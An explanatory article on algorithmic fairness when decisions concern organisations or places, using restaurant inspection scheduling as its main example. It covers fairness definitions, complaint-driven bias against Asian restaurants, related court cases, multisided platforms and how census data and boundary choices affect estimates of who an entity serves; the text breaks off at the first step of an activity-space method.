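# Algorithmic fairness for businesses, facilities and districts that serve mixed communities

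## What changes when a decision is about an organisation or a place

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions made by a statistical model or a fixed rule treat groups of people differently without good reason, and of how to correct them where they do. The field draws on computer science, law and political philosophy. In most of its examples, each decision is about one person who belongs to one group, as when a bank approves or refuses a loan or a university admits or rejects an applicant. Researchers then compare the decisions across groups. They call the characteristic that defines the groups, such as race or sex, a *protected attribute* if outcomes should not depend on it without good reason.

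When a health department schedules restaurant inspections, it assigns each date to a business, but the date affects diners, staff, owners and neighbours. Berger-Wolf, Howell and colleagues (2022), in *Open Problems in (Un)fairness of the Retail Food Safety Inspection Process*, describe a restaurant in a neighbourhood that is 50% White, 30% Black and 20% Hispanic. To compare inspection dates across racial groups in the usual way, an analyst must first assign the restaurant to one group. White residents are the largest group but make up exactly half of the neighbourhood, so the restaurant can't be classified under a rule that requires more than half. Labelling it White anyway would misclassify the other half of the residents, while labelling it "mixed" would create a group that none of them belongs to.

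*Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) studies how Chicago schedules its restaurant inspections. It uses the term *collective entity* for an organisation or place that receives a single decision affecting many people, such as a restaurant, hospital, school or district. The entity's *stakeholders* are the people the decision affects. Its *composition* is the share of stakeholders in each group, here (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the shares sum to one when the groups do not overlap. Singh and colleagues expect the same difficulty in fire safety, building safety, business licensing and the enforcement of environmental and accessibility rules.

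Other work also criticises fairness research for looking at people one by one. The doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) names the treatment of individuals as isolated data points as one of the field's two main limitations. However, Ferrara's remedies concern networks and rankings, and the restaurant needs a different remedy.

### The standard definitions, for people

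A is a person's group, Y is what the decision-maker wants to know (for example, whether an applicant would repay a loan), and Ŷ is the decision, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

*Demographic parity* requires that outcomes be distributed alike in every group. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, the share of people who get a yes must be the same in both:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections to demographic parity. A bank can satisfy it by lending to qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group. And if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity prevents the bank from lending to exactly the people who will repay, even if it can predict perfectly who they are.

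Their alternative is *equal opportunity*, which requires that outcomes be alike across groups among the cases that truly merit the decision. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

A perfect predictor passes this test. A stricter version, *equalized odds*, adds the same condition for people who would not repay.

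*Individual fairness* does without groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment. They suppose a distance d(x, y) that measures how much two people differ for the task at hand, and a rule M that gives each person a probability for each outcome. The rule is fair if, for every pair of people,

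D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. With the simplest choice of D, if two loan applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must lie between 60% and 80%. Everything then hangs on d. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it, and they count justifying it among the hardest parts of their proposal.

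### From a yes or no to a waiting time

Every restaurant on the list is eventually inspected, so the outcome to compare is how long each one waits. Blandin and Kash (2021), in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, give the general reason for comparing outcomes instead of predictions. The usual formulas compare predictions and assume that a prediction of 1 is good for the person, which is false for a borrower who goes on to default. Blandin and Kash therefore replace the prediction with the person's welfare W, and require that every group have the same probability of reaching an acceptable level τ.

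Singh and colleagues make a similar move but compare averages. Let T be the number of days until a restaurant's inspection. Demographic parity becomes the requirement that

E[T | A = a] is the same for every group a,

where E stands for the average. For equal opportunity, let Y = 1 mean that the inspection finds a critical violation, a breach of the food code of the kind most likely to cause illness. The requirement is then that

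E[T | A = a, Y = 1] is the same for every group a.

Singh and colleagues give more weight to the second, because the inspections are meant to find violations early. The choice between an average and a threshold also matters. Waits of 20 and 20 days have the same average as waits of 5 and 35, but if the longest acceptable wait is 30 days, only the 35-day wait is a failure.

The formula for individual fairness needs no change when x is a restaurant and M(x) is a set of probabilities over inspection dates. But d now has to compare restaurants, perhaps by their hygiene records. Two restaurants with equally clean kitchens would then get similar dates whoever eats there. This is a reasonable guarantee for owners, but it does little to protect diners as groups. Dwork and colleagues prove that their condition leads to demographic parity only when the two groups are close to each other under d. If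 the restaurants that serve one group have worse records, the rule can be fair to every restaurant while that group's diners still have a different average wait for an inspection.

Singh and colleagues mostly let A be the region of the city where a restaurant is. Each restaurant has one address, so E[T | A = a] is well defined and the method works, but it fails when A is race.

### Where the fit fails

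The formulas for T look like slightly modified loan formulas, and they keep assumptions that hold for loan applicants but not for restaurants.

An average over the rows of a loan application table is an average over people, because each row is a person. Inspection tables have one row per business, and the people affected by a business may want different things. An early inspection protects diners but may cost the owner money. Even for diners, it is not always clear whether more inspections are better. Berger-Wolf and colleagues point out that people of lower socioeconomic status suffer more from foodborne illness and more often live where food shops are scarce. Too few inspections leave them exposed to illness, but too many may close the shops they depend on.

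Another problem is how to label each restaurant. E[T | A = Black] is the average of T over restaurants labelled Black, but the formula doesn't specify whether the 50/30/20 restaurant is one of them. Singh and colleagues conclude that models built on simple binary attributes are a poor fit for some of the groups they care about.

Standard fairness definitions also ignore an organisation's size. Suppose a café with 50 diners waits 10 days for its inspection and a canteen with 5,000 diners waits 30. The average wait is 20 days if each restaurant counts equally, but almost 30 if each diner does. For loan applicants the two averages are always the same, because each applicant is one person, so the standard definitions did not need to distinguish between them.

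The last assumption is that everyone inside an entity fares alike. In their analysis of race, Singh and colleagues explicitly assume that all residents near a restaurant have equal access to it and benefit equally when an inspector finds a violation. An analyst with only one date per restaurant has little choice but to assume this, but someone who eats there daily has more at stake than someone who goes twice a year. The assumption is even weaker for a hospital, where two groups of patients may wait for different lengths of time in the same emergency room. A *within-entity gap* is a difference in how one entity treats its own groups. A *between-entity gap* is a difference that arises because different entities serve the groups, and it is the only kind an analyst can detect from inspection dates alone.

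Blandin and Kash identify another assumption, that a decision about one individual has no effect on others. Their counterexample is the drawing of electoral districts, where how well a district represents a voter depends on who else lives in it. Inspection schedules are similar because the number of inspectors is limited. An earlier date for one restaurant means a later date for another, so helping one group of diners usually delays inspections for others.

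### More groups, and groups that overlap

Allowing more than two groups does not solve the problem of mixed restaurants, because each restaurant still gets only one label. Singh and colleagues already let the group label A take any number of values, but a restaurant that is partly White, partly Black and partly Hispanic would still have to be assigned to one of the three.

A more serious attempt lets groups overlap. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show why this matters for people. Take a population split evenly and independently by race (Black or White) and by sex, and a rule that says yes to Black men and White women only. Half of the men get a yes and so do half of the women, half of the Black people and half of the White people. Each attribute on its own looks fine, yet no Black woman ever gets a yes. Kearns and colleagues therefore demand approximate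 parity across a very large family of subgroups. For demographic parity the condition on each subgroup is

α × β ≤ γ

where α is the subgroup's share of the population, β is the gap between its rate of yes decisions and the overall rate, and γ is the tolerance. Black women in the example have α = 1/4 and β = 1/2, a violation of 1/8, while women as a whole and Black people as a whole score zero. Checking every subgroup in such a family is computationally hard in the worst case, so in practice the researchers alternate between fitting a classifier and searching for the subgroup with the largest violation.

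Each subgroup in this scheme is a function g that returns 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. In the paper's own experiment, each of the 1,994 records is a US community, and the 18 protected attributes are numbers such as the percentage of residents who are Black or Hispanic. The task was to predict which communities have high rates of violent crime. The method's error ranged from about 0.21 with no measured unfairness to about 0.12 with an unfairness of 0.025, compared with 0.30 for always predicting low crime. But the search forms subgroups by taking a weighted sum of the 18 numbers and cutting it at some value. If the cut is at 30% Black, a town at 29% is excluded, while towns at 31% and 95% both count equally as members. Because α is a share of communities, a small town also counts as much as a large one. The fairness guarantee therefore applies to sets of towns and does not translate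 directly into one for Black residents.

*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), has the same structure. If a predictor is calibrated, an event happens to about 20% of the people to whom it gives a 20% chance of that event. Multicalibration requires approximate calibration within every set in a large collection of overlapping sets. A person can belong to many of these sets at once, but each set's membership function takes only the values 1 (in the set) and 0 (not in the set).

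Assigning the restaurant to all three racial groups would make its 20% Hispanic share count as much as its 50% White share. Worse, if every restaurant in the city has at least one diner from each group, the three groups contain the same restaurants. E[T | A = a] is then equal for every group under any schedule, including one that puts every mostly Hispanic restaurant last.

Fractional membership already appears in the literature, but there it expresses uncertainty about which group a person belongs to. Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024), in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, consider people whose group nobody has recorded. One of their two methods assigns each person to the most likely group. The other spreads the person's prediction error over all groups in proportion to how likely each is, so that someone might count 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 towards three groups.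 The same arithmetic would suit the restaurant, but its fractions would describe a neighbourhood that really is mixed, so better information would not reduce them to a single group as it could for a person.

Work on places can involve decisions about people or about the places themselves. *Individual and group fairness in geographical partitioning* (2025) covers seven demographic groups and 78 district offices, but it assigns each person to an office, and the protected attribute is a category the person belongs to. The standard definitions apply because the unit is still a person. *Attraction-Repulsion clustering with applications to fairness* (2019) instead groups New Jersey schools into districts and records each school's protected attribute as the number of students in each category. These counts preserve both the school's composition and its size, which is close to what the restaurant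 needs.

The basic definitions allow such an attribute. Hardt and colleagues note that equalized odds, which requires the decision to be independent of A given Y, also covers continuous and structured attributes, although they work mainly with the binary case. Berger-Wolf and colleagues propose letting A be a distribution, such as 50/30/20, and observe that existing fair classification algorithms generally cannot handle one, though some recent measures accept a single continuous number. They leave open how to choose the relevant stakeholders, what to do when sets of stakeholders overlap, and how to protect subgroups among them. The composition also changes as people relocate or officials redraw boundaries.

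### Four restaurants

An invented city with four restaurants can illustrate the competing answers. Each restaurant has 1,000 diners, and every diner belongs to either group P or group Q. All the diners at a restaurant face the same wait for its inspection, and a longer wait is worse for them.

| Restaurant | Diners | Share from P | Share from Q | Days until inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 90% | 10% | 20 |
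| B | 1,000 | 60% | 40% | 10 |
| C | 1,000 | 40% | 60% | 30 |
| D | 1,000 | 10% | 90% | 10 |

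## Deciding whose interests count

The table of four restaurants treats a long wait as bad because it reflects the diners' interests, but an owner might prefer to wait. Ho (2017), in *Equity in the Bureaucracy*, studied food inspections in Seattle and the surrounding county, and gives the example of an inspector who requires a restaurant to install a new refrigerator, which costs the business money but protects its patrons. Ho concludes that without data on customers and employment, nobody can tell whether stricter enforcement at Asian restaurants would help or harm the Asian community. So before an analyst measures any gap, someone has to decide whether the health department owes fairness to the business and its owners, to the people who eat there, or to both.

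### Owners and diners

Suppose two restaurants have refrigerators with the same fault. The owner and all the diners at the first belong to group P, and those at the second belong to group Q. An inspector visits the first on day 10 and the second on day 30. Q's diners eat badly stored food for 20 days longer, but P's owner has to pay for a new refrigerator 20 days sooner. An analyst who looks only at diners will report bias against Q, while one who looks only at owners will report bias against P.

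Visiting both on day 20 would settle both complaints. Being fair to both owners and diners is harder when they belong to different groups, because a schedule can then be even for one and uneven for the other. The next table shows three possible schedules for four equally busy restaurants, in days until inspection.

| Restaurant | Owner | Diners | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
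| 1 | P | P | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | P | Q | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | Q | P | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | Q | Q | 30 | 30 | 10 |

Under schedule 1, diners from both groups wait 20 days on average, but P's owners wait 10 days and Q's owners 30. Under schedule 2, both groups of owners wait 20 days on average, but P's diners wait 10 days and Q's diners 30. Schedule 3 gives both groups of owners the same average wait and does the same for diners, so fairness to owners and fairness to diners don't always conflict. But if restaurants 1 and 2 are the ones with dirty kitchens, the department finds the violations soonest under schedule 1, and it must weigh that against the owners' complaint.

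Owners and diners also have different kinds of complaint. An owner can fairly ask for no more inspections, and no harsher ones, than a competitor whose kitchen is equally clean, but has no good claim to keep serving food from a broken refrigerator for another 20 days. A test of fairness to owners should therefore compare restaurants with similar hygiene. Diners care about how long they are exposed to a hazard, regardless of what the owner deserves.

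In Chicago, Singh and colleagues measured fairness to diners, meaning the population that the restaurants serve. Berger-Wolf and colleagues suggest a way to include owners as well, by setting different fairness requirements for different stages of the process. They consider whether the schedule is fair to the people who live near a restaurant, and whether the inspector's written reasons are fair to the owner. A department could meet one of these requirements and fail the other. Written reasons are unfair to an owner if they depart from the official guidelines, contain racially coded language or apply a different standard from the one applied to other restaurants.

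Berger-Wolf and colleagues warn that poorer diners can suffer from too many inspections as well as too few, because shops may close over the violations found or the cost of complying. For these diners, "earlier is better" holds only up to a point, and a fairness measure that rewards every extra inspection could lead to a schedule that harms them.

### Complaints against Asian restaurants

The best-documented case of unfairness to owners comes from attempts to target inspections using customer complaints and online reviews. Ho and Altenburger (2019), in *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, found that such targeting can disproportionately harm Asian establishments. In an article for Food Safety News (2019), they describe matching more than 77,000 New York inspections from 2010–17 with food-poisoning complaints to 311, the city's non-emergency phone line. For Seattle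 and King County, they used more than 13,000 inspections and 152,000 Yelp reviews from 2006–13. In both places, Asian restaurants drew more complaints than other restaurants with the same inspection score. Liu (2020), in *Making the Grade*, reports their estimate that Asian restaurants in New York were 42% more likely to receive a food-poisoning complaint after controlling for the score. In Seattle, words such as "vomit" and "diarrhea" appeared more often in reviews of Asian restaurants, again after controlling for the score.

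If complaints trigger inspections, Asian restaurants will get more visits than equally clean competitors. This assumes that inspection scores measure cleanliness fairly, which Ho's earlier work gives some reason to doubt. If reviewers call Asian restaurants "gross" more often than other restaurants with the same score, customers may be biased against them, or inspectors may be lenient towards them. Ho analysed nearly 60,000 King County inspections and found that inspectors differed in how they treated Asian restaurants, even after accounting for each inspector's general strictness. One inspector gave non-Asian restaurants about 8 violation points on average and Asian ones about 35 more, while some generally tough inspectors were relatively lenient towards Asian restaurants.

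Ho and Altenburger think customers are the more likely source of the gap. Customers see the dining room, but most of the risk is in the kitchen, and people often blame their last meal for an illness that takes days to develop. *Consumer Reviews and Regulation* (2024) supports the first point with evidence from New York, where Yelp reviews were informative about hygiene that customers experience directly but less so about other kinds. Lenient inspectors could still account for part of the 42%.

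Targeting inspections by Yelp reviews could also be unfair to diners, by leaving some places under-inspected. Ho examined a model by Jun Seok Kang and colleagues that used reviews to predict inspection results in Seattle. Adding reviews to a restaurant's inspection history raised the model's accuracy from 72% to 81%, and the model associated Vietnamese, Thai, Mexican, Japanese, Indian and Chinese cuisines with worse scores. But Ho could match only about 6,000 of King County's 11,500 licensed food establishments to a Yelp page. School cafeterias and nursing homes generally had no reviews. Areas with more Asian residents had fewer reviews, and a 10% increase in the Asian population was associated with five to twelve fewer per establishment. Inspectors who followed the reviews would therefore look harder at Asian restaurants that have many reviews and spend less time in Asian neighbourhoods.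 A single figure for "inspections affecting the Asian community" could hide both errors by combining them.

Correcting the data is difficult. Ho and Altenburger tested a remedy that Pope and Sydnor proposed in 2011. It uses the contested characteristic when fitting the model, then averages it out when making predictions. This is meant to stop other variables from standing in for it. The remedy may work poorly when the groups have very different data. For example, if "pho" appears almost only in reviews of Asian restaurants, the model has little data for estimating what the word would mean in a review of any other restaurant. Common machine-learning techniques made the problem worse.

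### Companies and districts in court

An owner bringing such a case may have to sue in the company's name, and judges have disagreed about whether a company can have a race. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a nonprofit developer wanted to build housing for people with low and moderate incomes in a mostly White suburb of Chicago, and the village refused to rezone the land. The US Supreme Court said that the developer, as a corporation, had no racial identity and could not be the direct target of the alleged discrimination. The race claim went ahead because another plaintiff was a Black man who worked in the village and hoped to live in the new housing. The constitutional claim then failed because the plaintiffs had not proved that the village acted with a discriminatory purpose.

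Federal appeals courts have treated some companies as having the race of their owners, which judges call an *imputed racial identity*. In *Thinket Ink Information Resources v. Sun Microsystems* (2004), the Ninth Circuit let a company sue for race discrimination when all its shareholders were Black and it held a federal certification as a minority business. The Fourth Circuit reached a similar result in *Carnell Construction v. Danville Redevelopment and Housing Authority* (2014) for a builder with a Black owner and a state certification. Because the imputed identity comes from ownership, a restaurant with a White owner and mostly Black diners gains no Black identity from this reasoning, and diners treated badly by an inspection schedule would need a claim of their own.

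In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the law against ethnic discrimination also protects people outside an ethnic group who suffer the same disadvantage because of a measure aimed at that group or falling mainly on it. CHEZ, an electricity company, normally put its meters about 1.7 metres above the ground. In a mostly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, it put them six to seven metres up, where residents couldn't read them, citing tampering and unlawful connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district and was not Roma, complained of ethnic discrimination. According to the European Court of Justice's summary of the ruling (2015), the practice seemed out of proportion to its aims even if people had abused the meters. The Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian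 court. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity* reports that CHEZ agreed to move the meters before the Bulgarian court ruled.

Cox (2015), a lawyer at the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, explains why this does not let everyone complain. If a company charges disabled passengers for a companion's seat, the passenger can object and perhaps the companion can too, but other travellers have suffered no harm. Nikolova was harmed because she could not read her meter, while customers in non-Roma districts could read theirs. Cox also questions whether CHEZ's policy was necessary. Another supplier had put meters at normal height in a different mostly Roma district, where residents paid 95% of charges.

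Under the Court's reasoning, non-Roma people harmed alongside Roma, such as Nikolova, are victims too. In a comparison of group averages, however, their bad outcomes make the discrimination look smaller. Suppose that Roma make up 80% of a district where everyone has an unreadable meter. The bad outcomes of the other 20% worsen the non-Roma average, which shrinks the measured gap between Roma and non-Roma. An auditor who wants to catch a case like this should also compare the district as a whole with other districts.

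### Platforms with duties to both sides

Online platforms face a choice like the one between owners and diners when they decide what to show their users. *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (2017) distinguishes fairness to consumers, who receive recommendations, from fairness to providers, who supply the items, and notes that some systems need both. A credit card company that recommends its own bank's cards has only consumers to consider, because all the products come from one provider. *Multi-stakeholder Recommendation and its Connection to Multi-sided Fairness* (Burke, 2019) adds side stakeholders, who are affected by a recommendation but neither receive it nor supply the item. One of its examples is the food delivery app Uber Eats, where a recommendation to a diner brings business to a restaurant and work to a courier. In food inspections, the diners correspond to consumers, the owners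 to providers and the neighbours to side stakeholders.

*The Many Faces of Fairness* (Smith, Buhayh and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 23 employees of Kiva, a nonprofit whose website lets people lend small sums, often $25, to borrowers in 79 countries. Some employees judged fairness by results, and others by whether people excluded from finance got an equal chance. Employees also said that some lenders wanted to decide for themselves which borrowers deserved money, and that Kiva had a duty to follow certain rules.

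These ideas favour different people. The loans that would most change a borrower's life are often the riskiest, so promoting them helps borrowers at the lenders' expense. Promoting safe loans protects lenders but can leave out the people Kiva exists to serve. One employee rejected this trade-off, arguing that a lender who gets $25 back can lend it again and do more good in total. Gender raised a similar problem. Women have less access to finance worldwide, but their loans get funded more readily than men's on Kiva, so equal opportunity could mean promoting either women's loans or men's.

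Smith and colleagues also report that Kiva's local lending partners often pay a borrower before anyone on the website has funded the loan. If the loan then fails to attract funding, the borrower already has the money, but the partner bears the loss and has less to lend to its next applicants. An analyst who compared only the borrowers pictured on the site would miss these later applicants, who have the most at stake.

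Asking employees has limits. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) points out that the interviews covered lenders, borrowers and lending partners without involving them directly. A follow-up at Kiva, *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), has the same weakness but includes a useful exercise. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues held three workshops with nine employees and asked which fairness consideration would be the biggest win for lenders and the biggest liability for borrowers, and then the reverse. Participants in each workshop agreed on three indicators. The most popular were how many lenders became regular users and how often loans got funded when they were about to expire or nearly complete. Nobody could combine the indicators into an overall verdict, because nobody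 could predict how improving one would affect the others. The number of regular lenders is also an odd measure of fairness. Employees argued that returning lenders bring more money for borrowers, but Kiva would want lenders to return anyway, and the number doesn't show which borrowers benefit.

*Recommending With, Not For* (2025) proposes that designers interview stakeholders, turn what they hear into mathematical definitions of fairness, and then discuss those definitions with stakeholders in focus groups. It also observes that researchers rarely study how to explain a system's decisions to providers, who are much like a restaurant owner waiting for an inspector's reasons.

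### A procedure for listing interests

A health department, or anyone else making decisions about collective entities, could work through four steps before choosing a fairness measure.

1. List everyone the decision affects, inside and outside the entity. Check that the people who appear in the data are the ones who bear the outcome, since at Kiva they often are not.
2. For each stakeholder, write down the outcome that matters and whether more of it is better, worse, or better only up to a point.
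3. Show the list to people from each category and ask them to correct it. For each pair of stakeholders, ask what would be a win for one and a liability for the other.
4. Publish the list, say whose outcomes the fairness measure will compare, and name the conflicts it leaves unresolved. Settling them takes a rule for combining interests, which is a separate choice.

For an earlier restaurant inspection, the list might begin like this:

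| Stakeholder | Likely effect of an earlier inspection | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Diners | Less time exposed to a hazard | The only affordable food shop nearby closes |
| Owner | Earlier repair costs and a risk of penalties | The visit prevents an outbreak that would ruin the business |
| Staff | A safer kitchen | The restaurant closes and they lose their jobs |
| Diners at other restaurants | A longer wait for their own inspection | The department hires more inspectors |

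A department that sides with diners could then say that it will compare waiting times across groups of diners and separately check that owners with similar hygiene records get similar treatment. It should add that it does not yet have a measure of the jobs or shops lost through enforcement.

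## Measuring whom an organisation or place serves

A health department that has decided to compare waiting times across groups of diners needs to know who eats at each restaurant. Few restaurants could tell it, so analysts usually look at who lives nearby, which can be badly wrong. Suppose that 20% of the residents around a restaurant belong to group P, but half of its diners come from a district across town that is 80% P. If the diners from each place are typical of the people who live there, P's share of the diners is

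0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%

An analyst who relied on the local figure would estimate that 200 of 1,000 diners belong to group P, when 500 do. A late inspection would then seem to burden mainly group Q.

### Five ways to estimate a composition

| Method | What it needs | Main source of error | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of the census area | An address and a public table | Users who come from elsewhere | Schools with fixed attendance zones |
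| Residents within a radius | An address, a population map and a choice of distance | The wrong distance; barriers such as rivers | Corner shops, playgrounds |
| Catchment model | A population map and some record of real trips | Users who travel for reasons other than convenience | Supermarkets, hospitals |
| Phone visit data | Location data from apps, with each phone's home district | Groups whose phones are missing from the data | Restaurants, parks |
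| The entity's own records | A note of each user's group | Missing entries; people who stayed away | Schools, hospitals |

For the restaurant above, the census area gives 20%. Singh and colleagues used areas of this kind, census block groups, in Chicago.

Drawing a circle around the address helps when a restaurant stands at the edge of a census area and many of its neighbours live in the next one. A small circle might still give 20% here. A circle wide enough to include the district across town would give 50% if the two places had equal populations, but it would also give 50% for the café next door, whose customers are all local. A circle also ignores travel time. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position: Spatial Fairness* that even houses at the same road distance from a hospital can have very different travel times because of traffic or poor public transport.

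A *catchment model* gives less weight to people who live further away. If area i has nᵢ residents, a share pᵢ of them belong to P, and wᵢ is the weight for the area's distance, the estimate is

P's share = Σ nᵢwᵢpᵢ / Σ nᵢwᵢ

Suppose the two districts have equal populations, the locals live 1 km away and the others 2 km, and each district's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its distance. The weights are then 1 and 1/4, and the estimate is (0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) / 1.25 = 32%. This is still 18 points too low, because people are crossing town for a reason other than convenience, perhaps the food.

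Phone data would pick up those trips. The analyst counts the visitors from each district and combines the counts with each district's census composition. But the data cover only people whose apps share their location. Saxena and colleagues note that phone type and app use vary with age and socioeconomic status, so the data may under-represent some groups. If the data include 10% of the local diners but only 5% of those from across town, the analyst sees 50 local phones and 25 from across town, and estimates P's share at 40%. Counting each local phone as 10 diners and each of the others as 20 gives the correct share of 50%. This method corrects only for differences in coverage between districts. If P's members are less likely than their own neighbours to appear in the data, the resulting error remains.

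All four methods also assume that the people who come are typical of where they live. If the restaurant serves food that members of P especially like, they might make up 90% of its diners from across town and 30% of the local ones, and their true share would be 60%.

Hospitals and schools often know each patient's or pupil's group, so analysts don't have to guess it from an address. But their records leave out anyone who stayed away. If a hospital treats members of P so badly that they go elsewhere, its records will contain few P patients, and the bad treatment will appear to affect hardly anyone from P. Comparing the records with a catchment estimate can reveal this. The analyst must also choose between counting people and counting visits. If 100 members of P eat at a restaurant ten times a month and 100 members of Q eat there once a month, P accounts for half the diners but 91% of the meals.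 Counting meals is the better way to measure exposure to a dirty kitchen.

### Errors in the census figures

Every method except the entity's own records depends on census figures for small areas. In the United States, many of these come from the American Community Survey, a rolling sample survey. Its main small area is the *tract*, which ideally holds about 4,000 people, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding and Using American Community Survey Data* (2020). The median tract's sample was 296 in the 2007–2011 survey, compared with 605 in the long questionnaire that the survey replaced, according to the National Academies. Because some responses count for more than others, the sample of 296 was about as precise as a simple random sample of 209.

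For a group that makes up 20% of a tract, a sample of 209 gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points at the Census Bureau's 90% confidence level. The real margin is probably nearer 7 points. Members of a household often belong to the same racial group, and the average tract had only about 135 completed interviews, according to *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*. Both margins are much smaller than the 30-point error from assuming that all the restaurant's diners are local.

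Estimates for smaller subgroups are much less precise. Spielman and Folch (2015), in *Reducing Uncertainty in the American Community Survey through Data-Driven Regionalization*, report that in over 72% of tracts the margin of error for the number of poor children under five was larger than the estimate itself. The pandemic reduced precision further because the survey collected only two-thirds of its usual responses in 2020, as the Census Bureau's *Increased Margins of Error in the 5-Year Estimates* explains. In the 2016–2020 estimates, 9 of 17 key figures had a standard error above 30% of the estimate in the median tract, so the file failed the Bureau's quality standard. The Bureau still published it because no other source covers such small areas, and expected similar effects in every later file that includes 2020. The 2021–2025 estimates, which the Census Bureau (2026) plans to release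 in January 2027, will be the first after these to exclude 2020.

The Bureau's practice of dividing the standard error by the estimate can confuse an analyst who works with shares. *Reliability of the American Community Survey Estimates of Risk-Adjusted Readmission Rankings*, which concerns hospitals, calls an estimate highly reliable if this ratio is below 12% and unreliable if it is above 40%. Suppose P's share is 20% and Q's is 80%, each with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The ratio is 20% for P and 5% for Q, so only Q's share counts as highly reliable, even though the two shares always have errors of the same size because they sum to 100%. Margins of error for shares are better reported in percentage points.

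Tract figures also lag behind the population because they average five years of responses. If P's share of an area rises steadily from 20% to 40% over those years, the published figure will be about 30%. The Census Bureau (2026) publishes more current one-year estimates only for places with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a shorter set of tables. Saxena and colleagues recommend repeating fairness audits regularly, since gentrification and migration can undo an earlier result.

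Small-area figures may become scarcer. The Census Bureau has protected people's privacy partly by adding random noise to its statistics. Wang (2026), in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, reported that a new order bans this and that the Bureau may release less data as a result. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) raises the same concern about race and ethnicity data, which composition estimates need most.

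An analyst can use simulation to account for sampling error in the gap between groups, by repeatedly drawing each area's composition at random from its likely range and recalculating the gap. *Quantifying uncertainty due to sampling error in a social vulnerability index* applies this approach to an index of neighbourhood vulnerability, but the approach is rare in fairness work. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *B-Fair*, argue that existing spatial methods ignore the uncertainty in local demographics and so risk false confidence. Their alternative estimates a continuous demographic surface, with a range of likely values at every point, but they use it to assess decisions about individuals.

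### When the boundaries change the answer

Spielman and Folch reduce sampling error by merging neighbouring areas, but merging can also change an area's composition. For example, a restaurant might be in the second of four equally populated blocks in a row, where P's shares are 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. If the census office joins the restaurant's block to the first block, the restaurant's area is 20% P. If it joins the block to the third instead, the area is 50% P, although nobody has moved and the diners are the same. Geographers call this dependence on the size and boundaries of areas the *modifiable areal unit problem*. In *Examining select sociodemographic characteristics of sub-county geographies for public health surveillance*, some US tracts changed class, including for their share of minority residents, after analysts merged them into larger units.

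Fairness scores have the same weakness, since they depend on how the map is divided. Xie, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness by "Where"*, draw a map on which a model is right everywhere in the left half and wrong everywhere in the right half. Dividing the map with a vertical line down the middle gives regions with 100% and 0% accuracy, while a horizontal line gives two regions with 50% each. The same model therefore looks very unfair under the first division and perfectly fair under the second.

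The researchers' remedy is to score a model on many sets of boundaries. They tested this on satellite maps of crops in California, using 24 grids with up to five rows and five columns. When common crops counted for more in the accuracy score, training a model to be equally accurate across one set of four strips made its accuracy only about 2% more even over all 24 grids. Training it on grids drawn at random from the 24 made its accuracy 21% more even. When every crop counted equally, the improvements were 24% to 31% with the single set of strips and 39% with the random grids. Fairness across one set of boundaries therefore sometimes carries over to others, but an analyst can't rely on it.

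He, Xie and colleagues (2022) set out to exploit this in *Sailing in the Location-Based Fairness-Bias Sphere*, training models to look fair on some grids and biased on a target grid, while keeping overall accuracy about the same. The more grids a model had to look fair on, the less room there was for hidden bias, and the target grid sometimes ended up less biased than under an ordinary model. Their experiments changed the model but kept the boundaries fixed, and both papers deal with crops and plantations. They show that such steering is possible, but offer little evidence of how often it happens when the decisions affect people.

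A department could do something similar by promising equal waits across its own districts while waits remain unequal across neighbourhoods. Saxena and colleagues recommend reporting how a fairness measure varies across several plausible sets of boundaries, such as tracts and zip codes. Someone with no stake in the score should also set the boundaries, because they can be drawn to improve it. *Fair Spatial Indexing* (2023), for example, presents a method that draws neighbourhoods partly to reduce calibration error. Using an entity's own records avoids the problem because nobody has to draw an area.

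### Linking people to all the places they visit

Most spatial audits give each person one location, usually home. Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, instead use a person's *activity space*, the set of places where they regularly spend time. Their example is a bank's model that approves 60% of applicants in general but only 40% of those who regularly visit a certain place of worship, a discount supermarket and a particular residential block. The method has five steps:

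1. Find each person's stops, which in the tests meant staying within 50 metres of a point for at least 10 minutes.
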